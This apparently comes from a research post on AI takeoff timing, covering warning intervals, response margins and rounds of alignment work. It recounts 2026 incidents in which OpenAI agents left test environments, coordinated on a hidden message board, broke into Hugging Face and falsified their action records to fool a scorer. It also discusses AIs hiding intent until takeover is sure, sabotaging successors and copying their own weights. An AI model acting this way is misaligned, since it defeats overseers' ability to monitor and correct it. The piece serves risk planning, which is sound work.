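Suppose that in world B people's ability to reduce the risk starts to fall in month 14 and declines steadily to zero in month 22. Half of it is gone by month 18, which gives the two-month warning interval in the earlier table. If an analyst instead set the point of no return at the loss of a quarter, it would fall in month 16, the same month as the warning, leaving no interval. Setting it at the loss of three-quarters would give four months. A government that needs six months to respond would be too late under all three thresholds. In world A, the same eight-month decline is centred on month 20, and the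 thresholds give warning intervals of 16, 18 and 20 months, all long enough for that government. The choice of threshold is worth debating at length only when the time needed to respond falls within the range of intervals that the competing thresholds produce.

Operators may also not notice when they lose the ability to change outcomes. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to hide 95% of what it was doing would wait to avoid being caught, whereas an AI certain of hiding everything would act. Operators could mistake the waiting for good behaviour, and might learn only afterwards that the period without incidents had been their last chance to intervene.

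A single date is even harder to find if people lose influence gradually. Kulveit et al. (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI could gradually displace people from economic, cultural and political life, with losses in each area reinforcing the others, until the change was effectively irreversible. This implies that an end point exists, but they identify no event that would mark it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a more definite end, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. That event would have a date, but society might have lost the resilience needed to survive it long before then.

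How much influence has been lost also depends on whose influence is measured and how much they had to begin with. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* distinguishes power concentrating in a few hands from everyone losing power at once. Under an AI-backed dictatorship, most citizens would have passed the point of no return, but the dictator would not. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether present institutions serve people as well as the gradual account assumes.

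Definitions of "loss of control" disagree about whether it is final. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't necessarily treat it as irreversible, while the International AI Safety Report describes it as having no clear path back. The playbook proposes three degrees, which are deviations that are easy to contain, bounded loss of control that people can contain with great difficulty, and strict loss of control, such as human extinction. A planner who ended the warning interval at the first bounded event might give up too early, since people could still contain it, but waiting for a strict event would leave no time to act.

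Stix and colleagues also describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access, permissions and capability to cause loss of control once something goes wrong. Entering it isn't a point of no return, because they think people could remain in this state without losing control by testing and constraining the systems. The concept helps planners because organisations can record the permissions they grant. It is less useful when people stop checking the systems, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) calls passive loss of control, as opposed to active loss, in which the AI undermines its overseers. In the passive case, people might be able to resume oversight, but an observer couldn't be sure until they tried.

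Jedlička doubts that the decline would be steady. He argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the possibility that people would fight back. He expects organised resistance like that of the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. He also expects countries to diverge, because European labour protections and the Chinese state's control over its economy would shape AI's spread differently from American markets. On this view, trends could reverse, and there would be no single worldwide date after which outcomes could no longer be changed. The expectation of powerful AI might also cause an upheaval before the technology arrived.

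His argument is a good reason to estimate the end point country by country, but a weaker reason to think that people can always recover. He admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he explains how technological lock-in makes early choices hard to undo. Resistance also takes time to organise, and it would do little against an AI that had quietly won over the few officials able to stop it.

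### Events that can stand in for the end point

Since nobody can observe the point of no return directly, a practical plan needs an event that people can observe instead.

A capability milestone suits a company deciding how much freedom to give a particular model, because the company can test the model first. Ajeya Cotra of METR defines several in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. In AI research, AI reaches "adequacy" when it could make some progress with no people involved, "parity" when removing it would slow research more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed research up. In 2026 she guessed that adequacy would come within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. She places full automation a little beyond parity, at the point where the leading company could fire all its technical staff and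 lose less than 25% of its pace. She calls that threshold arbitrary and warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can double or triple the median forecast.

Adequacy would be hard to notice, because no company would hand over its research to systems that could barely do it. Even a clear milestone can come before or after the point when outcomes can no longer be changed. A company might safely contain a very capable model for years, while a much weaker persuasion tool might do lasting political damage. A model able to hide its abilities might also deliberately fail the test for a milestone.

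A company deciding whether to let AI build its next model needs to know whether that AI could sabotage the successor's training. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid takeoff, a model called Agent-4 subverts its overseers while preparing to shape Agent-5. If Agent-5 inherited its aims and the company retired the older systems, people might have no trustworthy AI left to check with. The ability to sabotage doesn't by itself mark the point of no return, because a company that discovered the problem could go back to an earlier model. *AI 2027 Response* adds that Agent-4 might hold back its work on Agent-5 because it didn't want to be replaced. From outside, that could look like ordinary slow progress, so the company could conclude little from finding no sabotage.

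Theft of model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, is a better end point for decisions about security. Once someone else has a copy, the developer can't retrieve it or switch it off, so protection has to be in place beforehand. The thief could be an AI. Yudkowsky imagines one that builds a hidden version of itself elsewhere on the internet and steals computing power to run it. But people can still respond to the risks after losing control of one model, as they can with the many models whose weights developers have deliberately published. The danger depends on what the model can do, how much computing power the thief has, and how soon better models overtake it. A theft may also go unnoticed for months, in which case the recorded date would be later than the actual one.

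AI that could sustain itself without people is the most concrete of these stand-ins and probably the latest. Cotra defines it as a population of AI systems, with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they need, that could keep copying itself if every human died. The definition suits forecasts of human extinction, because an AI that killed everyone before reaching this stage would also destroy itself. It could also help a government decide how much of the chip and power industries to let AI run unaided, since reaching this stage depends on deployment as well as ability. But Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over the world earlier, by manipulating or coercing people into doing the physical work it still needs. She also expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work and nobody knows whether the remaining workers are still needed.

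Forecasts for this milestone differ widely. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a median of 50 years and a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. Lee points to robots' clumsy hands, their cost and need for repair, and the unwritten knowledge of workers in chip factories. Cotra thinks better AI could overcome much of this. Even if Lee is right, a government would be mistaken to use his date as its end point, because he expects that AI directing willing people through cameras and earpieces could in theory run a whole society a decade or more before robots could replace them. Cotra calls full self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone" and thinks weaker versions will matter more for policy, such as ones based on how many people a given AI population still needs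 and how skilled they must be. She suggests that the number could fall to thousands, while Lee thinks it would be perhaps tens of millions, because somebody has to be on hand at every distant mine and broken cable.

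## Setting the starting point: warning signs and the time needed to respond

The warning interval starts with the first clear warning sign, so its length depends on what people accept as a warning. Two commenters on *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a forum post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, used the word differently. They were discussing an experiment in which an AI system trained on a boat-racing game learned to collect points by circling instead of finishing the race. One counted it as a minor warning about rewarding an AI for the wrong thing. The other thought a warning had to alarm people who had ignored the existing evidence, which would probably take a death or the loss of millions of dollars. The first replied that a problem could count even if developers caught it in training and nobody was harmed, provided it could create agreement among experts.

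The stricter commenter came to accept this, but each definition suits a different decision. Agreement among experts might persuade a company to stop a training run, whereas legislators may do nothing until voters are alarmed. An analyst can therefore define the first clear warning sign as the earliest evidence that would lead the decision-makers to act. Suppose that experts in hypothetical world B agreed about the danger in month 10, but legislators ignored them until a public accident in month 16. The point of no return comes in month 18, so a company that listened to the experts would have eight months to act, and the legislature would have two.

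### Evidence that AI is powerful and evidence that it is dangerous

Davidson's two kinds of clear evidence, that AI is dangerous and that it will transform the world, support different decisions. The *Takeoff speeds report* limits the first kind to evidence of risks that could become existential as AI improves, such as clear evidence that a misaligned system is seeking power. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice doesn't count, however much harm it does. By late 2026 there was plenty of public evidence of the second kind, such as the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete. A government can use this to start drafting laws and hiring experts, but it doesn't show which danger the laws should address.

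Evidence that a model could do severe harm is different again, because it doesn't show that the model would try. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which links capability levels to safeguards, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level, and slowed the model's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the finding on 1 September, so the company had started to act 25 days before it was sure. It could do so because its policy already set out what a Critical model would require.

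### Warnings that only the developer sees

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an in-house research model. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team noticed about a month before the end of June that agents were accessing the internet without permission and leaving one another messages on an improvised board. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* dates this to late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged the message board, and on-call staff decided to let the test continue.

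The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. By then it had contained the attack and gone to the police, but it didn't know who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the attackers, and it made this public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

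OpenAI staff thus had evidence of agents escaping their test environment about eight weeks before the public did. A warning interval that starts with the public reports is right for judging Congress, which couldn't act on signs it hadn't seen, but it starts about eight weeks too late for judging OpenAI.

### Calculating the margin

Whether a warning comes early enough depends on how long people take to respond to it:

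margin = warning interval − (time to detect + time to agree + time to decide + time to implement)

Detection ends when somebody notices the event, and agreement ends when enough of the people whose consent matters accept what it means. They then have to choose a measure and put it into force. With a response time of six months, the margin is 18 − 6 = 12 months in world A and 2 − 6 = −4 months in world B. A government in world B therefore has to finish at least four months of the work before the warning.

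The same formula can describe what happened at OpenAI if we treat 11 July, when the attack peaked, as the deadline for stopping it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents nine days later. Counting from the alert of 27 June, the warning interval was 14 days and the response took 23, so the margin was −9 days. Counting from late May, the figures are roughly 45 and 54 days, which again gives −9. The starting date doesn't affect the margin, because the margin is the date of the deadline minus the date on which the response takes effect.

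The starting point cancels only if the interval and the response time are measured from the same event, and it is easy to mix two by mistake. An analyst who measured the interval from the late-May sightings but the response time from Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July would get 45 − 4 = +41 days and wrongly conclude that OpenAI had reacted with weeks to spare.

The choice of starting point still matters in a forecast, because weak evidence takes longer to act on. Starting from an early, ambiguous sign gives a longer interval than starting from a disaster, but people will also argue longer before they act. A faster takeoff shortens the interval, and the inattention that Davidson associates with it also lengthens the response, since distracted people take longer to detect a problem and agree about it.

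Averages can also hide the risk of being late. Suppose the warning interval is equally likely to be 2, 6, 12 or 18 months, and the response time is equally likely to be 4 or 9 months. The average margin is +3 months, but the margin is negative in three of the eight combinations. A government would do better to ask how likely it is to be late and how much harm that would cause.

### Response times in 2026

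OpenAI announced a pause in training on 18 August, but it had already begun responding to the Hugging Face attack, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the incident, the company stopped runs in its research clusters in which its leading models could execute code or use tools connected to the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models that it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, 39 days after it had identified its agents. Most of the delay in OpenAI's response came before it knew what had happened, and it took its first measures very soon after it found out.

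The delay was longer in Australia. Early on 19 June (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test got into non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website that publishes health statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails that the Australian government released on 23 November. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, the company emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, at a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, which agency staff checked once a day. They read the email almost 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety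 Institute learned of the incident on 19 September.

| Stage of the Medicare incident | Dates (Australian time) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gets in, until OpenAI records the incident | 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 days |
| OpenAI records it, until it tells the agency | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days |
| OpenAI's email, until the agency takes the site offline | 10 to 15 September | 5 days |
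| Total | 19 June to 15 September | 88 days |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 88 days. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". That explains at most the 29 days after OpenAI recorded the incident, because nobody there had noticed it before then. The company started its wider review only after the Hugging Face attack. The Medicare incident came 19 days before that attack began, so with prompt detection OpenAI would have known in June that its agents were entering other organisations' systems.

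A published list of incidents can make the first warning look later than it was. On 16 September, OpenAI released a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and six reports, which did not include the Medicare case. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that cases affecting third parties go on a "Slow Track". The delay is reasonable because publishing a flaw before its owner fixes it could help attackers, but incidents in which an agent reached someone else's systems may therefore be the last to appear.

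### The time it takes to pass a law

Legislation is much slower. Illinois took 16 months to adopt its law on advanced AI, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which was introduced on 24 January 2025 and adopted on 29 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*). The governor signed it in July, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. However, the largest developers don't have to comply with its rules on safety frameworks and independent audits until 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). That is just over 35 months after the bill was introduced.

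The last part, from the governor's signature to the start of the audit duty, takes about 18 months. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 23 in that time. Models that could complete 16-hour tasks at the signing would be succeeded by models that could complete tasks of about 360 hours, or nine working weeks, when the audit duty began. At METR's faster estimate of a doubling every 89 days, the factor would be about 70. These figures extend a trend in task length, and nobody knows whether danger grows in proportion. Still, the first models audited under the law will be several generations newer than the ones legislators had in mind.

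Audits also add delay. DLA Piper (2026) describes them as annual checks on whether a developer complies with the law's section on safety frameworks, so an auditor might discover a lapse up to a year after it began, or three more doublings. Reporting rules work faster. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a 72-hour rule had covered the Medicare incident from the day OpenAI recorded it, the government would have known by 15 August instead of 10 September. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident, because developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

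The Illinois timetable is a poor guide to an emergency, because governments can act much faster after a shock. The legislature adopted the law before the Hugging Face attack and chose the later dates, presumably to give companies time to prepare. By contrast, the United States enacted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported that a Democrat and a Republican had proposed a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that the bill would also require AI companies to report incidents.

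Agreeing on legislation took longer than drafting it. In mid-September, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) still reported no consensus, although talks in a Senate committee were continuing. More than four months after the disclosure, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) described federal guardrails as something Democrats would attempt in the next Congress, against President Trump's resistance to anything that might hinder the industry. The six-month response time in the two-world example therefore looks optimistic for the United States, unless the warning is far more frightening than this one.

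### Warnings that people dispute or stop noticing

A warning sign can mark the start of the time available to respond only if people agree on what it means, and experts, companies and governments can all disagree. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that, within days of OpenAI's disclosure, outside experts argued that the company's own policy should already have required it to pause development of the models involved. In August OpenAI slowed down, while Anthropic concluded that its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of the companies' usual roles. The companies were judging different models, so both could have been right, but a legislator looking to the industry for guidance would have found two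 different answers. The Australian government gave different assessments of a single incident. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the prime minister calling the incident "obviously unacceptable" and his deputy calling its impact "relatively minor".

The known facts may also change while people are still arguing. Early accounts held that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. On 26 August METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent analysis and told Forlini that the agents could already produce the answers. The agents wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could make it look as if they had found the answers legitimately. Trying to deceive the scorer is closer to the misalignment that worries safety researchers than stealing answers, which is ordinary cheating. Outsiders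 learned this five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack is a warning by Davidson's standard. The attack was clear evidence that developers couldn't reliably contain or monitor their agents. It was weaker evidence of power-seeking, because the agents gathered access to do well on a test, and neither OpenAI nor the independent investigators found a larger plan. Sceptics and pessimists can therefore both cite the incident, but pessimists are right that an AI can collect passwords and conceal its actions without wanting power for its own sake.

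People can also get used to a warning. OpenAI found that its agents learned during one training run to probe and exploit their environment when their tools failed, and that the training sometimes rewarded them for it. A commentator in *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* argues that this was "not that hidden" and just happened more and more often. When each week is only slightly worse than the last, no single week stands out as the first clear warning. Staff who handle alerts can get used to them in a similar way. If one alert in 200 is serious, someone who dismisses them all will be right 99.5% of the time. Incidents are also becoming more common, and each further case is less likely to make news. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models that the UK AI Security Institute recorded during cyber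 testing.

OpenAI has since tried to remove the argument from the process. Under its new rules, the monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and staff should pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A rule like this would have halted the test on 27 June, two weeks before the peak of the attack. Monitoring takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of what the monitored work uses. The 30 minutes is a target, and OpenAI has not yet published how often it meets it.

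### Misbehaviour that gives no warning

Faster alerts help only with misbehaviour that somebody can see. In the Hugging Face case, the agents altered the records of their own actions to get past the scoring program. Investigators could reconstruct events because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning in plain language. Nat Purser, who works on policy at an institute that favours compulsory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful and their reasoning becomes harder to understand.

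An AI that waits until it is sure a takeover will succeed, as Yudkowsky imagines, would give no warning. According to a commenter on Hubinger's post, this doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. If an AI learns to deceive people and to judge its chances before it is able to take over, the first attempt people see will succeed, even if all three abilities improve smoothly. Another commenter objected that a deceptive AI would try smaller things first, such as tricking a chief executive into handing over the company's money, and people would learn from that. The first commenter replied that the company would try to recover the money and shut the AI down, so a far-sighted AI would hold back. But people constantly deceive one another despite the risk of punishment, and AI systems with imperfect judgement may do the same. The warning disappears only if the AI learns to judge its chances well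 before it becomes powerful.

Hubinger's own argument depends on advanced AI systems being alike. He expects the first one to cost far more to train than to run, so its owner will run many copies and most other organisations will pay to use it. He expects rivals that build their own to copy the method that worked, and the first system to help build its successors. If the first system is misaligned, almost all the others probably will be too. Hubinger concludes that we are unlikely to get a warning of deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training while waiting for a chance to pursue other aims. A lone deceptive AI might act too early because its developers could replace it with a system that had different aims. Systems that share the same aims have no reason to hurry, and could wait until they could all act at once and people could no longer recover.

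Suppose ten AI systems are in use and each has a 20% chance of failing in a small, visible way before any of them can do something catastrophic. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one warning is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. If the systems are near-copies that fail together or not at all, the chance is 20%.

Critics on the same thread doubt that the copies would be so alike. Organisations adapt a general model to their own purposes with further training, known as fine-tuning, and one commenter thinks alignment depends heavily on this stage. Hubinger answers that once a model is general enough, fine-tuning mostly determines which task it does and doesn't change its aims. The commenter also points out that identical systems could still compete if each had selfish goals. Hubinger concedes that similarity would do little to stop researchers from finding problems in training or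 the laboratory, but he doubts such findings would have the same effect as a real accident. He compares them to studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory without the example of Chernobyl.

The Hugging Face attack supports part of his argument, because similar systems coordinated easily. About 1,200 agents running on only two models found one another on the message board and exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. But they didn't act in unison, since agents joined gradually and about 500 stayed out, and their joint failure was small enough for people to learn from. Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models hacked real systems during testing, so the warnings came from several developers. However, these were impulsive agents chasing a score, and they left their plans where investigators could read them. Hubinger worries about patient systems that leave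 nothing to read, and we can learn little about those from the 2026 incidents.

### How strong the responses were

The 2026 incidents led to responses, which is evidence against the view that people will ignore every warning short of catastrophe. OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", isolated its test environments more strictly and extended its monitoring. Its largest training run resumed 39 days after it had identified its agents. If capabilities double every four months, that is about a third of a doubling, and the real loss was probably smaller because OpenAI continued training at a smaller scale. OpenAI also said it slowed down partly because Astra might have reached the Critical level, so the incident doesn't account for the whole response.

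Governments mostly used existing powers. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI by late August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. In November California sued the company, accusing it of knowingly testing potentially dangerous models without proper oversight, as iDNES.cz's *Kalifornie žaluje OpenAI. Vývoj nových modelů podle ní ohrožuje veřejnost* reports. Lawsuits may make developers more careful, but they address past conduct and may take years to decide. The accord that leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September relies largely on voluntary measures. Australia set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

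OpenAI's new monitoring is probably the most useful result so far, because it could shorten the response to the next incident from weeks to an hour, however much warning there is. But it covers only one company, which can change its own rules. Response times in 2026 also may not predict later ones. A disaster with many deaths would end arguments that took months this time. On the other hand, Hugging Face noticed the attack itself, and misbehaviour without an alert victim could go unnoticed for longer than the 54 days OpenAI took to record what its agent had done in Australia.

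## Estimating the alignment work possible on systems close to dangerous

If a government halts a training run in response to a warning, it only postpones the danger unless researchers make the next system safer before training resumes. How much they can do depends on which systems are available to study. In 2019, for example, nobody could have watched 1,200 AI agents organise themselves on a message board, because no such agents existed. Funders and developers therefore need an estimate of how much alignment work researchers can do while near-dangerous systems are available.

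### Why near-dangerous systems teach researchers more

Davidson values alignment work on near-dangerous systems because they resemble the dangerous ones. This resemblance helps researchers find problems that appear only in capable systems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, note that some failures have no benchmark (a standard, scored test), either because they are new in the most advanced models or because they were too minor in weaker models to seem worth measuring. The resemblance also helps researchers test remedies, since a remedy that works on a similar system is more likely to work on the dangerous one than a remedy tried only on an old chatbot.

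Takeoff speed also affects who does the work. Shlegeris (2022) argues in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect...* that in a slow takeoff, many alignment problems will first appear in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. Companies would then work on those problems for commercial reasons, so researchers worried about catastrophe should look for the ones companies will neglect. In a fast takeoff, these researchers would have to do a much larger share of the work themselves.

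Companies have most reason to fix the faults that their customers notice. Training a model to please the people who rate its answers removes visible faults, but it can also teach the model to hide others. A long period with near-dangerous systems could therefore produce a lot of work on obvious misbehaviour and much less on concealed misbehaviour.

Work on weaker systems still helps, partly because it saves time later. If a team needs three months to build a test for deception and two weeks to run it on a new model, building the test early leaves more of the time with near-dangerous systems for finding and fixing problems.

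### Counting the rounds

To estimate how much work is possible, an analyst chooses the range of systems that count as near-dangerous, forecasts how long the frontier will stay in that range, and divides that time by the length of one cycle of finding an alignment problem, fixing it and testing the fix. If the frontier takes 18 months to cross the range and a cycle takes three months, researchers can complete six cycles.

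The range should run from the weakest system whose failures resemble those of the dangerous one to the strongest system that people could still contain if it turned against them. Setting the lower limit too low inflates the number of rounds. An analyst who included two earlier years of chatbots would count 14 rounds instead of six, but would learn little from the extra eight about how agents behave over long tasks. Setting the upper limit too high is more dangerous, because a failed test on a system that people can't contain might itself be the catastrophe.

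Estimates of the time spent in the range usually extrapolate a trend. Suppose the range runs from models that can complete 16-hour tasks to models that can complete 512-hour tasks, which is five doublings. The frontier would cross it in 20 months if task length doubles every four months, and in about 15 months at METR's 89-day doubling time. That leaves time for six complete three-month cycles at the slower pace and four at the faster one. Nobody knows whether danger increases in step with task length, so the choice of range is probably a larger source of error than the trend.

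A cycle ends only when someone has tested the fix. Anthropic described most of a cycle in its September 2026 assessment of the incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It could not find a single cause, though it suspects that changes to its training had already reduced the biased reasoning involved. It then added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model can't solve within the rules, to see what the model does. The next model's results on those tests would complete the cycle.

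Outside researchers may get fewer rounds than the company's staff. If they receive each new kind of system three months after employees do, they have 15 months instead of 18, enough for five rounds instead of six.

The number of rounds also says nothing about how much each one achieves. As a rough model, suppose that a share *h* of a system's flaws never shows up in the available tests, and that each round removes a share *p* of the flaws that do. After *n* rounds, the share of flaws remaining is

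h + (1 − h)(1 − p)^n

With *h* at 10% and *p* at 50%, about 21% of the flaws remain after three rounds and 11% after six. Another six rounds would lower that by only about one percentage point, because almost all the remaining flaws would be ones the tests can't reveal. After six rounds, researchers would therefore gain more from improving the tests than from having more time.

### Measuring takeoff by useful work

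In his 2019 forum post *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, Vojtěch Kovařík proposed defining takeoff speed by the amount of possible work instead of calendar time. Bostrom fears a fast takeoff because people would have no time to react, but Kovařík replies that the technology might also make people faster. If developers reached human-level AI by simulating human beings in virtual environments, and the simulated people kept the values of the originals, humanity would be working faster. Kovařík thinks the takeoff could then be fully controlled even if superintelligence followed within days.

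If simulated researchers thought 1,000 times as fast as ordinary ones, five days would give each of them nearly 14 years of working time. In Kovařík's less exotic example, AI automates most of today's programming and makes code easier to reuse, so every computer scientist becomes 100 times as effective.

The simulation example is safe because Kovařík assumes the simulated people share our values. If the fast workers were AI systems whose aims nobody had checked, they could do just as much work in five days, but people would have much less reason to trust it. A measure of useful work therefore has to include some judgement of whether the workers are trustworthy.

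Kovařík suggests two possible measures of the work done between human-level AI and superintelligence, and describes both as anecdotal. One is people's total economic output in that period. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so a ten-day takeoff would score about $2.7 trillion and a ten-year one about $1,000 trillion. This measure only reproduces calendar time unless AI makes people much more productive or simulated people count as people. The other is the number of AI safety papers published in the period. In the study by Chen and colleagues, AI agents wrote a short paper for each of the 1,601 training methods they proposed. Judged by the number of papers, that would be an enormous amount of research, and the total would include papers on the dozens of methods that the researchers excluded for cheating.

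The start and end points also need changing. A weaker system might take people past the point of no return before human-level AI exists, and much of the valuable work on near-dangerous systems could also happen before human-level AI. For decisions about risk, it makes more sense to count the work possible between the first near-dangerous system and the point of no return.

A commenter on the post supported its aim but objected that nobody knows how much work will be available or how much is needed to align a superintelligence. They argued that a forecast of available work could be badly wrong because people can achieve far more in a crisis than anyone expects, as factories did during the Second World War. They concluded that the proposal leads back to wanting more clock time, especially time in which people treat the problem as a crisis.

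The objection is much stronger against some uses of the measure than others. Suppose a planner thinks that researchers need between 3 and 12 rounds, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Six rounds are then enough in 50% of cases and nine in 79%. A planner choosing between a policy that allows six rounds and an equally costly one that allows nine can choose the second without estimating the requirement. But a developer deciding whether six rounds are enough to continue safely has to estimate it.

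Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* makes a rare attempt at such an estimate, for a developer that hands over almost all the work of aligning future systems to AI. It expresses the work required as the ratio of the effort needed to keep each new generation trustworthy and competent at this work to the effort needed to make it more capable. The ratio could be negligible or as high as ten. If the capability gains take two months of the developer's computing power, a ratio of one half adds one month and a ratio of ten adds 20. Redwood guesses that, after a good start, the AI systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead over other dangers, such as one month. This assumes that the first systems given the job aren't secretly working against their developers. Redwood also expects that developers will have a poor idea of the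 time needed even when they have to decide.

### Work that more people can't speed up

A developer short of time can hire more researchers, but this helps only with work they can do in parallel. Researchers can test a model in thousands of situations by dividing the situations among themselves. Developing a theory of how a trained system comes to have aims is closer to serial work, in which each step depends on the one before.

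Suppose a safety programme needs 720 researcher-months of testing and a theory that has to go through four consecutive six-month stages. Forty people can finish the testing in 18 months, but the theory takes 24 months however many people work on it. Some alignment researchers think the problem contains a lot of serial work, so they object when developers speed up AI to have better systems to study. Speeding up AI may bring in many more researchers near the end, but it uses up years the theorists needed.

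Adding teams can still speed up serial work, because several teams can attempt the same stage by different routes. If one team has a 10% chance of making the breakthrough in each six-month attempt, it will need ten attempts on average, or 60 months. If ten independent teams work at the same time, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds in each six-month round, so the breakthrough will take about nine months on average, though never less than six. Extra teams help less if they all try the same idea.

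This gives funders a reason to start the theoretical work early and hold back some of the testing money until near-dangerous systems exist. The case for funding theory now is even stronger if Shlegeris is right that companies will do much of the visible testing in a slow takeoff.

AI could change which work counts as serial. Redwood thinks systems only as capable as top human experts might work more than 30 times as fast as people. At 30 times human speed, a six-month stage that consisted entirely of thinking would take about six days. AI can't speed up a stage as much if the stage depends on long experiments or on people reading and accepting the result.

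### When AI speeds up both kinds of research

The same AI systems that help with alignment will also help developers build more capable AI. If a share *f* of each cycle can't be sped up, and AI does the rest *k* times as fast, the whole cycle runs faster by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

Suppose that long test runs, human review and similar tasks make up 60% of an alignment research cycle, and that AI does the remaining 40% ten times as fast. The cycle then takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of its original length, so alignment researchers work about 1.6 times as fast. If capability research becomes three times as fast, the 18 months with near-dangerous systems shrink to six. In those six months, alignment researchers do about nine months of work at the old pace, half of what they would have done without the acceleration.

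The table uses the same assumptions but varies the share that AI can't speed up.

| Share of the cycle that AI can't speed up | Length of a cycle | Complete rounds in 6 months | Worth, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 months | 7 | 21 |
| 40% | 1.4 months | 4 | 13 |
| 60% | 1.9 months | 3 | 9 |
| 80% | 2.5 months | 2 | 7 |

Researchers come out ahead only if the share of the work that AI can't speed up is below about 26%. If that share is 60%, better AI wouldn't help much, because even if AI did its part instantly, six months would produce only as much work as ten months without AI. After the tenfold speed-up, the slow part takes up about 94% of the cycle, so nearly all further time savings would have to come from shortening that part.

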